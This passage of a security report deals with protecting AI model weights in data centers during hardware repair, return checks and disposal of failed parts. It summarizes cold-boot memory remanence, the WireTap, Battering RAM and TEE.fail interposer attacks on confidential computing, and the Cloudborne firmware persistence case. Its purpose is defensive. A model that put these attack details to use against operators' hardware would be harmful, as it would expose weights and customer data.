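share of bytes intact = (1 − error rate)⁸

Random guessing would get 0.4 percent of bytes right, so nothing useful remained after two minutes.

After testing more modules, 3mdeb concluded that there is no practical difference between DDR4 and DDR5. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that most modules lost all useful data within 10 seconds at room temperature, but one took two minutes. The company therefore advises waiting two minutes before leaving a machine unattended. It didn't test chilled modules.

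All of these decay times come from laptops and desktops. Servers normally use ECC memory, which stores extra bits to correct errors. 3mdeb could not measure how quickly ECC memory decays because the Supermicro server board it tried overwrites all of its memory at startup, before any test program can read it. This protects data if someone restarts the server, but the test does not show how long a removed module keeps its contents. Halderman and colleagues warned that ECC modules also retain data after power loss, and that their error correction could help an attacker.

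### Data left in accelerator memory

HBM is a type of DRAM, so its charge must leak away too. It usually runs hot, which should speed the loss. But none of the decay studies above tested HBM, so their figures for ordinary modules don't establish a safe waiting time for an accelerator.

While an accelerator has power, data in its memory doesn't decay, and software can read it with ordinary commands until something overwrites it. According to Gu and colleagues, a host administrator can freely access the memory of NVIDIA's H100 unless confidential computing is on. Moving a job to another server doesn't necessarily clear the memory it used, so the original server could still hold the weights when an engineer runs diagnostics on it with administrator rights.

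| | Leftovers that software can read | Leftovers after power loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read them | An administrator, or a later user if nothing clears the memory | Someone at the rack |
| How long they last | Until something overwrites them or the power goes off | Seconds to minutes, longer if cold |
| Main defense | Clear the memory or reset the accelerator | Encrypt the memory, or wait under supervision |

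With confidential computing on, the H100 scrubs protected memory that a program no longer needs. A reset also deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the server can access it. Gu and colleagues pieced this together partly from NVIDIA's patents, because the firmware is secret. They also found that some signals that coordinate scrubbing travel unprotected, and reported their findings to NVIDIA. An operator that relies on scrubbing should therefore ask NVIDIA which driver and firmware versions fix the problem.

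Scrubbing doesn't encrypt the memory, and the H100 keeps working data in HBM as plaintext. The evidence on newer accelerators is less clear. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights on the newer B200 as encrypted even in the accelerator's memory. However, its detailed list of what the B200 encrypts includes only the connections to the processor and other accelerators and the channel that carries commands. The paper measured speed and did not audit security. Operators should assume that HBM holds plaintext unless the manufacturer confirms otherwise in writing.

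NVIDIA's threat model includes someone removing a whole accelerator from the server, but it excludes opening the chip package and probing the memory directly.

Older research suggested that storing the same value in a memory cell for a long time can physically change the cell, an effect called burn-in. Halderman and colleagues discuss burn-in but studied only leftover charge. Weights can stay in the same cells for weeks, so an operator planning to resell accelerators from a sensitive site should ask the manufacturer about burn-in.

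### How much a short interruption could expose

Suppose a server has 2 TB of ordinary memory in 32 modules of 64 GB each, and eight accelerators that each hold an eighth of a 1 TB model.

| What someone might obtain | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes, or 240 expanded | No weights, but possibly access to a drive that has them |
| A customer's 1,000-word message | About 6 KB | The whole message |
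| One memory module | 64 GB | At most 6.4 percent of the model |
| One accelerator | 125 GB in use | 12.5 percent of the model |
| All eight accelerators | 1,000 GB in use | The whole model |

Memory controllers often spread neighboring data over several modules, so one module would probably hold scattered pieces of the weights. Spreading the same model over a larger group of 72 accelerators leaves about 14 GB on each. A small model can fit on one accelerator. Asad and Grunseid ran a 120-billion-parameter model on a single B200, which held all of its weights.

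Decay also harms weights more than keys, because the expanded key could help someone correct errors in a key, and weights have no equivalent. If 0.1 percent of the bits changed in a model with a trillion one-byte weights, about 8 billion weights would be wrong. Whether the model still worked would depend on which bits changed.

The encryption key is therefore the more realistic target. If a cache drive holds the whole model, a recovered key could make the entire model readable, so a failed drive and a memory module from the same server shouldn't go into the same returns box.

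### Encrypting memory

Full memory encryption is the strongest protection against someone removing a memory module to read its data. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the modules and keeps the key on its own chip, so a removed module holds only ciphertext, even if someone chills it to slow the data's decay.

Encryption can slow a system, and Kumar and colleagues consider AES impractical for small devices and systems that must respond in real time. Yitbarek and colleagues calculated in 2017 that a processor could do much of the encryption work while it waits for memory to respond, with no added delay. Asad and Grunseid found that full confidential computing on a server with B200 accelerators slowed well-configured inference by 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent. Standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent of its performance. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai,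 a confidential-computing company, but they report that NVIDIA also measured small slowdowns for inference.

A 10 percent slowdown at a site with 100,000 accelerators would be equivalent to losing 10,000 of them, or $300 million of hardware at $30,000 each. But Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training slowdown to encrypting traffic between accelerators, so an operator that encrypts only ordinary memory should avoid most of it. Encrypting ordinary memory would still protect drive keys in a removed memory module.

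Encrypting ordinary memory doesn't encrypt HBM. It also doesn't stop every attack on a running machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that researchers compromised encrypted data on a server by attaching a probe to its DDR5 memory bus.

### Clearing memory and protecting keys

Software can overwrite a key as soon as it no longer needs it, and disk-encryption programs typically do this when an administrator disconnects the disk. The firmware can then clear the rest of the memory. *Dataplant* (2019) describes an industry mechanism that resets memory when the computer shuts down, or at the next start if the shutdown was not clean. If the power supply fails, the server cannot clear its memory before it loses power, and the reset at the next start does not clear a module that someone has already removed.

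Kumar and colleagues warn that clearing large memories delays startup. At an assumed 200 GB per second, clearing 2 TB would take 10 seconds, which hardly matters in a two-hour repair visit.

Another defense is to keep keys out of ordinary memory. Researchers have built systems that hold disk keys only in the processor's registers, its smallest and fastest storage. Registers hold little, so other sensitive data stays in memory, and the method usually slows encryption. Self-encrypting drives also keep their main key out of the server's memory, but the password that unlocks them may still pass through it.

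A TPM can refuse to release a key if the server's startup software has changed, but it can't protect the key after release. Halderman and colleagues found that BitLocker was vulnerable in its default mode even after a laptop had been off for a long time, because the TPM released the key automatically at startup. Servers that must restart unattended have a similar weakness, and a thief who has the whole server may not need a password. Storing the key on a separate machine that releases it only to servers on the operator's network protects the drives if someone steals the server.

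### Draining the server and waiting

Most repairs that remove a memory module already take longer than the data lasts at room temperature. A written procedure makes sure of it:

1. Once the server's jobs have moved, disconnect its encrypted drives so the software erases their keys.
2. Shut the server down normally.
3. Cut the power at the rack and record the time.
4. Keep the case closed and supervised until the waiting time is over.

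A reasonable wait after power is cut is 10 minutes. 3mdeb advises two, and the extra time allows for server memory, which it couldn't measure. Heat from recent heavy use should help, because warm memory loses data faster. According to 3mdeb, a normal shutdown makes no practical difference to how fast the data decays, but it gives software time to erase keys. Servers that crash skip that step, so waiting matters most for them, and they are also the most likely to need repair.

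If an escort stood by during every wait, 100 repairs a week would take about 17 extra hours. Staff can avoid this by cutting the power remotely while the engineer goes through the entry checks. They should confirm that the server has lost power.

Waiting for memory to lose its contents works only if nobody chills it. In the 2008 tests, chilled modules typically lost less than 1 percent of their bits in 10 minutes. The tool check at the door should therefore exclude freeze sprays and compressed-gas dusters, and the site can provide another way to remove dust. The escort should stay until the waiting time is over, even if the engineer leaves to fetch a part.

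Some memory modules are designed to keep their contents without power. They fit the same slots as ordinary modules, and Yitbarek and colleagues warned that an attacker wouldn't need to cool them to preserve the data. An operator should list these modules as storage and treat a failed one like a failed drive.

Technicians can replace some parts, such as many drives and fans, while the server runs. Its memory stays powered during these repairs, so the operator can't drain the server and wait for the memory contents to fade, and has to rely on encryption, locked cases and an escort for the technician.

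### Responding when someone opens the case

Halderman and colleagues suggested that a computer could overwrite its memory when someone opens the case or the temperature falls sharply. This requires sensors with backup power, since an attacker can cut the main supply first. Specialized security hardware has long had such protection, but adding it to ordinary computers could raise their cost considerably.

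Many servers have a switch that logs when someone removes the cover. An operator could link that switch to an automatic shutdown, but a loose cover or a faulty switch could then interrupt a training run on thousands of accelerators. Sending an alarm to the guards instead carries less risk and still reveals an unapproved opening. During an approved repair, the server is already drained, so staff can use the switch's log to check that nobody opened the case before the waiting time was over.

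## Checking a server after it has been serviced

Draining a server before a technician arrives protects the data in its memory but does not protect against anything the technician leaves behind, so staff need to check the machine before it returns to use.

### What one visit could leave behind

The most visible change is an added device, such as a small circuit board that sits in a port or between two parts and records the data passing through. Someone who opens the case and knows what belongs inside has a good chance of spotting it. A substituted board is harder to notice, because the technician has a legitimate reason to install a new one and a board with altered chips can look the same as a genuine one. Altered firmware (the software built into a component) isn't visible, and it survives the usual cleanup because reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drives doesn't change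 most firmware.

Most public evidence on these changes comes from researchers' experiments. The experiments show what is possible, but not how often anyone does it.

### The Cloudborne experiment

Some cloud companies rent out whole servers and pass each machine to another customer when a rental ends. In research published in February 2019, Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested whether one customer's changes could outlast that handover on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. The team rented a server, noted its serial numbers and changed a single bit in the BMC's firmware, inside a comment where it would do no harm. They also added an administrator account to the BMC. Then they returned the server and kept renting servers until they received the same one.

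IBM's cleanup removed the extra account but not the changed bit, and the BMC's logs and main password also carried over. The BMC was already running the latest firmware when the team first rented the server, so keeping it up to date did not prevent the change. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne. Its researchers worked remotely, and a field engineer with a diagnostic laptop may have more access than they did.

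IBM responded with a notice, reproduced in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019). IBM said it would rewrite the firmware on every BMC, erase the logs and generate new passwords before giving a server to another customer. It also cited the BMC's limited processing power and memory in the notice, and it rated the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, because a BMC has constant access to the server's files and memory and can send data to an outside network.

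Eclypsium sells firmware security, but its argument is stronger for an AI server, where the key to the weights easily fits in a BMC.

IBM's announcement also left it unclear whether the fix was in place. Tech Monitor reported Eclypsium's claim that it still had unauthorized access on the morning of February 26, after the firmware had reportedly been rewritten. Changes at other providers are harder to trace. ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn't Limited to IBM* describes an industry-wide problem and gives the same basic advice, which is to clean the firmware, passwords and logs between customers. An operator can do the same cleaning after every repair.

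### The interposer studies of 2025

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and carries the traffic between the module and the processor. Memory encryption should make that traffic useless to a thief. In 2025, two research groups published three studies that used cheap interposers to get past the encryption.

The attacks in these studies targeted the main forms of confidential computing on server processors. Intel's SGX protects part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a server with others.

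| Study | Memory | What it defeated | Reported cost | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the main board |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |

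SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about its identity and the software it runs. Remote customers rely on it before sending secrets, and anyone who has the key can sign false statements. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of the attack.

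Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven says leaves no trace. The university lists data-center maintenance staff among those who could reach the main board to carry it out. TEE.fail then extended this kind of attack to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Earlier work had put the price of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists can assemble it from second-hand parts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, which would fit within an ordinary repair visit.

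TEE.fail also undermined attestation for accelerators, without breaking into one. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and combined it with a forged statement from the processor. Their workloads then passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks while running without any protection. If a developer had released model weights to such a machine, its owner could have read them.

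### Why the encryption was not enough

All three studies exploit the same design choice. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies deterministic memory encryption as a major root cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and WireTap depends on it as well. In simplified form:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, memory address, data)

Because nothing in the encryption formula changes over time, writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer without the key sees only two ciphertexts. Once the observer learns which one means "yes", they can read every later answer. This works best on data with few possible values. Model weights vary far more, which is one reason the researchers targeted keys.

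Adding a counter that changes with every write would hide the repeats. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this, but it protected only 512 MB of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed the encryption so that it could protect 1 TB. Intel told them that no microcode update (a correction that the processor loads at startup) can fix the encryption in current processors, so servers bought today will probably have this weakness for as long as they are in use.

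### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel said it had made clear in 2021 that this encryption gives only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and that it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position and lists the affected DDR5 platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. AMD plans no mitigations.

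Schneier on Security objects that these protected areas are supposed to withstand physical access. Customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company may well agree. But the vendors had published threat models that exclude physical access before the attacks, so an operator that reads them knows it has to supply the physical security itself.

### Confidential computing against a technician

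Confidential computing protects the data on a memory module that a technician takes away, but it may not protect against a device left inside the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's design does not trust technicians who have access to hardware that isn't running, but does trust the company hosting the machine not to attack it physically while it runs. A planted interposer falls between these two assumptions because the technician installs it while the server is off and it operates after the server starts. The same company usually runs the building and the cloud software, so a customer has to trust it with the building but not with the software.

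NVIDIA's protection for accelerators depends on the processor's protection. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may watch the traffic between processor and accelerator, or try to replace the accelerator's firmware. But the protected virtual machine on the processor holds the code and data before they reach the accelerator, so a compromise there undermines all later protection. When papers on NVIDIA's accelerators describe weights as protected during use, this is true only within those limits.

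Leaving a working interposer in a current AI server still looks difficult for a technician acting alone. TEE.fail needs control of the operating system, which someone who only replaces parts shouldn't have, so an operator should never give the same person both administrator rights and hands-on access. Its DDR5 setup also used a logic analyzer, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals, which would be hard to hide in a closed server. Battering RAM's board is small, but it works only with DDR4. These attacks are getting cheaper, though, so they may not stay this difficult.

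### Proving where a machine sits

Someone who owns a suitable server can extract its attestation key at home and then pose as a data center. Ordinary attestation can't detect this, because it certifies the processor and the software it started but not the machine's location. Several designs also certify the location.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign a certificate containing the platform's unique identifier. Anyone checking an attestation can then see whether the identifier belongs to a known cloud company, for example. Intel supplies the feature with its attestation software, so it covers only Intel processors. AMD has a comparable key for registered cloud providers.

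*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which links the processor's attestation to a signed statement from the server's TPM. The cloud company certifies that TPM. The team built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. Getting the TPM's statement takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites from the paper.

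Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, appeared in September 2026 and works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors without a TPM:

1. The organization reads the unique chip ID from each processor's vendor-signed records.
2. It signs a certificate for that chip ID and publishes it.
3. A remote customer checks the attestation as usual, then confirms that the chip ID matches the organization's certificate.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The Arm tests used an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

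None of this stops a technician inside the building. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and leaves that problem to the organization. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is reasonable for a company, but a bribed or threatened technician has different incentives.

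Under these schemes, if a technician replaces a processor, the operator has to certify the new chip and revoke the old chip's certificate before the failed part leaves the site. Otherwise, someone who gets the old processor working again could present it as one of the operator's machines. TEE Anchor lets the operator publish its own revocations without waiting for the chipmaker.

### Before the server returns to use

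The return check works best when someone other than the repair technician does it while the server is disconnected from the production network. Each step of the check can catch some problems that the others miss.

| Step | What staff do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and photographs | Check seal numbers, then compare the open server with earlier photographs | A device under a heat sink, or one that the technician has already removed |
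| Serial numbers | Match the label and the number the part reports with the work order | A genuine part with altered firmware, or a forged label |
| Firmware | Rewrite it from a trusted copy and compare it with a known-good record | Chips for which the operator has no record |
| Attestation | Request signed reports from the processors and accelerators | An interposer, or a report signed with a stolen key |
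| Fresh keys | Replace BMC passwords, drive passwords and certificates | A device still inside, which could capture the new keys |
| Quarantine | Run test jobs without secrets and watch the network traffic | A device that only records, or waits longer than the quarantine |

Photographs are only useful if staff have a reference set for each server model, taken from fixed angles. An interposer adds height under a memory module, so a picture taken along the row of slots may show one module sitting higher than the others. Seals show whether someone opened a case or cable that the job didn't involve. The operator should lock up spare seals, because a technician with access to them can replace a broken one.

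To check firmware, staff compare its hash with the expected one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the contents changes. This comparison would have revealed the Cloudborne change, whereas checking the version number probably would not have. Something other than the firmware under test has to compute the hash, since altered firmware could report the expected value. Eclypsium points to Project Cerberus, an industry design that checks a server's firmware with dedicated hardware. Eclypsium also warns that some BMCs accept new firmware without verifying the manufacturer's signature, so an operator can make that check a condition of purchase. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's H100 verifies signatures on key firmware before running it.

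The firmware check should also cover drives and network cards, where Eclypsium says an attacker could hide malicious code. If the manufacturer won't supply a reference hash, the operator can record the hashes of several new units and look for differences.

Attestation is quick to run, but it depends on secrets inside the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so a valid signature isn't conclusive even where nobody has touched the hardware. The paper covers one older processor generation, and operators should check which of their machines use it.

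If staff install new keys before they inspect the server, a hidden device could capture the keys. Staff should install keys for real weights only after quarantine, and the test jobs can use temporary keys.

### The cost of quarantine and inspection

Quarantine keeps working servers idle:

servers in quarantine = repairs per week × days in quarantine ÷ 7

At 100 repairs a week, a three-day quarantine holds about 43 servers at any time. Their accelerators would have cost about $10 million at $30,000 each, but the servers are only 0.3 percent of the site's 12,500. A seven-day quarantine would hold 100 servers, or 0.8 percent. At the highest repair estimate of 430 a week, it would hold 3.4 percent, which is most of the 5 percent spare capacity that Cui and colleagues suggested for a large site.

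Labor is a smaller cost. If the checks take an hour per server, 100 repairs need four people at 30 working hours a week. An operator could save most of that by opening only a random sample, but sampling is weak against a single altered server:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share inspected)^(number of altered servers)

If inspectors check 10 percent of servers and never overlook an alteration, their chance of finding at least one altered server is 10 percent when one has been altered and 65 percent when ten have. Sampling may be enough for servers that run published models. Servers that hold an unreleased model need a check after every service visit, because a single captured key can expose the model.

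### Tamper protection in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft includes controls on tamper protection and inspection. NIST's inspection control lets an organization inspect equipment at random, on a schedule or when something looks wrong, and its guidance applies the control to equipment that has left the organization's controlled areas. That clearly covers a server returning from an outside repair shop, but a server repaired in its rack never leaves, so an operator should list repairs as a reason for inspection in its own rules.

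Unlike a seal, tamper protection can erase an accelerator's secrets even if the escort misses the attack. But a legitimate repair could also trigger it. The operator then has to decide whether the repair or something else triggered it, and needs someone with the authority to reload the secrets. If staff reload them routinely, a real attack would look like another false alarm.

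## Replacing failed parts and tracking them

After repairing a server, staff have to deal with the part that failed. A failed drive can still hold model weights or passwords, and several people may handle it before anyone destroys it.

### A failed drive's route out of the server

Suppose one of the eight cache drives in a DGX B300 fails overnight. Monitoring software raises an alarm that identifies the server, the slot and the drive's serial number, and an operations engineer opens a work order. If the drive still responds, the engineer erases it remotely. Failed drives often don't respond, so they leave the server with their data still on them.

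In the morning a technician removes the drive while an escort or second technician watches. They check the drive's label against the serial number on the work order, then seal the drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag before leaving the rack. The bag needs only the record number on it, since a thief could use a customer's name to work out which drives are worth taking. Both people take the bag to a locked storage room, where a custodian signs for it. The custodian should be someone who doesn't do repairs and can't approve disposal.

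A failed accelerator starts the same way but usually ends up with its manufacturer.

| Stage | Who holds the drive | Who holds the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and bagging | Technician, with a witness | Technician or manufacturer's engineer, with an escort |
| Locked storage | Custodian | Custodian |
| Decision | Custodian, while a security manager decides | Custodian, while a security manager decides |
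| Final trip | Whoever runs the site's destruction machine, with a witness | Courier |
| Destination | Disposal vendor, which receives the fragments | Manufacturer's repair depot |

Before the accelerator ships, staff should remove it from the operator's list of trusted hardware, as they would a failed processor.

### The missing drives at SAP

The German software company SAP lost four SSDs from its data center in Walldorf in November 2022. According to Data Center Dynamics, which relayed a report in The Register, an internal investigation found that someone had moved the drives to an unsecured building in the same complex, where a thief took them. SAP considered the data center a "secure location", but nobody physically checked people as they left.

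An SAP employee spotted a drive on eBay, bought it and confirmed that it was one of the four. It held personal records of more than 100 SAP employees. The other three were still missing when the story broke in June 2023, the month Malwarebytes published *Company finds lost SSD—and confidential data—for sale on eBay*. SAP said it had no evidence that confidential customer data or personally identifiable information had left the company on the disks. That is hard to reconcile with the reported contents of the recovered drive, but the account of the investigation comes from The Register's unnamed sources.

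Disks had reportedly gone missing from SAP's European data centers for the fifth time in two years. Exit checks might have stopped someone from moving the disks to the other building, and a custodian's signature would at least have shown who moved them.

### Why suppliers want the failed part back

Under a typical hardware warranty, the manufacturer sends a replacement and the customer returns the failed part through an RMA. A customer who keeps the part may have to pay for the replacement. The manufacturer wants the part back to confirm the fault, find its cause and reuse what still works. It may repair a returned board and send it to another customer, so an operator can receive a board that spent months in another company's server. That board needs the same firmware check as a server returning from repair.

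Returning a failed part conflicts with secrecy when the part can't be erased. MA-2 still requires staff to sanitize the part before it leaves, and they can't run an erase command on a drive that doesn't respond. Shredding the drive would satisfy NIST but leave nothing useful to return.

A paid media retention service, such as NVIDIA's, is a way around the problem. Dell and HPE sell comparable services, called Keep Your Hard Drive and Defective Media Retention. Names and coverage vary, so a buyer should settle these questions before signing:

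- Does the service cover only drives, or also accelerators, control modules and storage controllers?
- Can the customer add it later, or only when buying the server?
- What proof of failure does the manufacturer accept in place of the part?
- Do the diagnostic logs that the manufacturer requests contain passwords or customers' data?

### Return, destroy or keep

Without a retention service, a site can afford to keep every failed drive, but keeping every failed accelerator is expensive. If 1 percent of the 125,000 server drives at a site with 100,000 accelerators fail in a year and each costs $1,000 to replace, the site pays $1.25 million. At the replacement rates that Cui and colleagues found on the Delta computer, the same site would replace about 400 to 800 accelerators a year, which would cost $12 million to $24 million at $30,000 each.

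The data risk points the same way, so a reasonable set of defaults would be:

| Failed part | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Keep it and destroy it on site | It may hold weights, and staff may be unable to erase it |
| Accelerator | Return it after a supervised wait without power | Its permanent memory holds firmware and settings, not weights |
| Memory module | Return it after the same wait | Its contents fade, unless it is a type that keeps them |
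| Control module with BMC and TPM | Keep it | It holds passwords and drive keys |
| Storage controller | Keep it | Its backup flash may hold customers' files |
| Fan, power supply or cable | Return it | It holds no customer data |

A site with an unreleased model might also keep its failed accelerators, since nobody has published how long HBM retains data after losing power. The cost could rise sharply if the manufacturer replaces a whole tray of eight for one fault.

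Keeping a drive intact makes sense when investigators may need it, but a growing pile of old drives is a target. It can also undo the protection of striping if many of the drives come from one storage cluster. Destroying drives every week keeps the pile small, but they still need a guard until then. In one U.S. Department of Justice case, a man pleaded guilty over the theft and sale of hundreds of government phones, laptops and other devices awaiting destruction.

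### What a custody record contains

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, where and when. NIST's media protection controls require accountability for media in transit outside controlled areas but don't prescribe a form. A record for the failed cache drive could look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 4417 | Which entries belong to this part |
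| Serial number from the server's logs | X7731 | The drive's identity before it failed |
| Serial number on the label | X7731 | Whether the label matches |
| Server and slot | Rack 14, server 3, slot 5 | What data the drive probably held |
| Encryption | Locked, password on a separate key server | How serious a loss would be |
| Removed by, witnessed by | Two names, Wednesday 09:12 | Who first held the drive |
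| Bag number | 558201 | Whether someone changed the bag |
| Handover | Technician to custodian, 09:31, bag intact | Who is responsible from that moment |
| Storage place | Cage B, shelf 4 | Where a count should find it |
| Decision | Destroy, with the approver's name | Who authorized the outcome |
| Final event | Destroyed Friday 14:05, two names and a photograph | Whether the record can close |

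Both people sign at every handover, and nobody can edit an earlier entry. In the example, 19 minutes passed between removal and storage, so if the walk takes five minutes, someone should ask what happened during the other 14.

Records get weaker once a courier takes the part, because the courier signs for a box, not its contents. The shipping list should give the serial and bag numbers, and the record should stay open until the manufacturer confirms them.

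### The daily count

Each evening, staff can check the storage room against a simple sum:

parts in storage tonight = parts there last night + parts removed today − parts shipped today − parts destroyed today

If the shelves held 40 parts last night and staff have since removed 17 from machines, shipped 6 and destroyed 9, they should now hold 42. If the count is 41, someone has to find the missing part while everyone still remembers the day's work.

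The counts of parts removed, stored and shipped need to come from different sources. The servers' own inventories show which serial numbers disappeared, someone without a key to the storage room counts the parts on the shelves, and courier receipts show what left. If all the counts came from the technicians' notes, a drive that a technician never wrote down would be missing from all of them.

A theft at the Tamil Nadu Electricity Board in Chennai, India, shows what can happen when parts aren't counted promptly. Police say a contractor's repair technician took 18 hard disks holding official data from the board's headquarters on May 17, 2026, and sold them four days later. The board didn't complain to the police until June 2, and it reported only 14 missing disks, according to *One arrested for theft of 18 hard disks from TNEB headquarters* in The New Indian Express. Police later recovered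 all 18. The site was an office, not a data center, and the technician's alleged confession has not been tested at trial.

The daily count is a small job even at a site with 100,000 accelerators, because only about 14 repairs and a few drive replacements would add to it each day.

### When 200 drives leave the servers and 198 reach the shredder

Suppose an operator compares its records once a quarter. Server inventories show that technicians removed 200 drives, and the destruction log lists 198. The obvious conclusion is that two are missing, but comparing the serial numbers gives a different picture:

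| Serial numbers | Count |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 197 |
| Removed, but not in the destruction log | 3 |
| In the destruction log, but never removed from a server | 1 |

Three drives are unaccounted for, and nobody can explain one of the shredded drives. The totals differ by only two because the unexplained drive offsets one of the missing ones.

Staff look for each drive. They find the first on the wrong shelf. A courier receipt shows that someone sent the second to the manufacturer by mistake, so the operator asks the depot to return it or certify its destruction. The third has no log entry after its removal, but its serial number differs by one digit from the unexplained number in the log.

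A mismatch between the two lists could be a typing error, or it could mean that someone shredded a worthless drive and kept the real one. A photograph taken just before shredding, with the label and bag number visible, would help settle the question. Without one, staff have only fragments to check, so they should compare the lists before starting the shredder.

If the third drive stays missing, the operator should treat it as stolen and change every password and key it may have held. Knowing which server and slot it came from helps the operator estimate what else was exposed, which could range from scattered pieces of a model to several complete copies.

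A quarterly count also makes the thief harder to find. Staff may have to search 13 weeks of video, if the site still has it all, while with a daily count they would search one day.

### Thefts by staff and contractors

The closest published match to a data center's own disposal process is the federal indictment in *United States of America v. Ivan Sierra and Donald Wilson* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020). One defendant was a data center engineer for a Chicago company. He installed and removed equipment in Chicago and at a data center in Secaucus, New Jersey, and oversaw decommissioning. The company required him to send old equipment to a firm it had hired to destroy it. The other defendant worked for network providers and had regular access to the Secaucus site.

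Prosecutors allege that the two men stole servers and drives from both places between 2015 and 2018. The engineer allegedly photographed equipment in the Chicago offices with his phone, his partner chose what to steal, and the engineer shipped it by FedEx. Two resellers bought equipment from the partner, who allegedly made more than $500,000 and paid the engineer about $50,000. The Department's announcement, *Two Men Charged in Conspiracy to Steal Computer Equipment From Chicago Company* (2020), notes that an indictment is not evidence of guilt.

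The indictment doesn't describe the company's checks. As alleged, the engineer controlled both removing old equipment and handing it over for destruction. A colleague who compared the servers' inventories with the destruction firm's receipts could have noticed equipment that never arrived. A ban on phones near the racks would have made it harder to choose targets remotely.

A shipyard contractor in San Diego pleaded guilty to stealing nearly $600,000 worth of computer equipment from three U.S. Navy ships during maintenance, according to NBC San Diego. His eBay sales, which included two hard drives containing military communications, brought in just over $2,500.

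Such prices suggest that the thieves were selling hardware and gave little thought to the data. The same seems true of the Chennai disks, which allegedly sold for 75,000 rupees, or about 4,200 each. But these cases were discovered partly because someone sold stolen goods to strangers. A thief who wanted a model's weights would have no reason to put the drive on eBay, so the cases are weak evidence of how often people steal drives for their contents.

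A thief can also replace stolen parts with inferior ones, which leaves the count unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* reports that a supervisor allegedly did this with processors, memory and hard drives from Homeland Security computers, with damage estimated at $105,800. Comparing serial numbers with the previous day's inventory would reveal such a swap.

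### Why a label does not prove identity

Most of these checks depend on serial numbers, which people often read from a sticker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment over exports of AI servers that shows how little a sticker can prove. An outside broker and two men who worked for a U.S. server manufacturer allegedly used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and sent many of them to China without the required licenses.

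The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers at the company that had supposedly bought them. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. Before an inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce, security cameras recorded the broker and another man using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the stickers came from genuine servers, a detail that is not in the Department's summary.

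Photographs would not have helped either. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (2026) reports that one of the manufacturer's auditors allegedly received pictures and videos of the staged servers while enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. The charges are unproven. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the three men had ties to the company, which is not a defendant.

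The case concerns exports, but an operator that tracks failed parts by their stickers has the same weakness. With working equipment, the operator can switch it on and read the serial number electronically, and can also get a signed attestation from an accelerator, neither of which is possible with an empty casing.

A dead part may not be able to do either, so the custody record includes the number that the server logged before the failure. Staff can also weigh the part and compare it with a known example of the same model, which would expose an empty shell but not a cheap drive of the same model with another drive's label. The best protection against that kind of swap is to seal the drive at the rack in front of a witness, so that nobody is alone with it unsealed.

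### Freight theft in 2026

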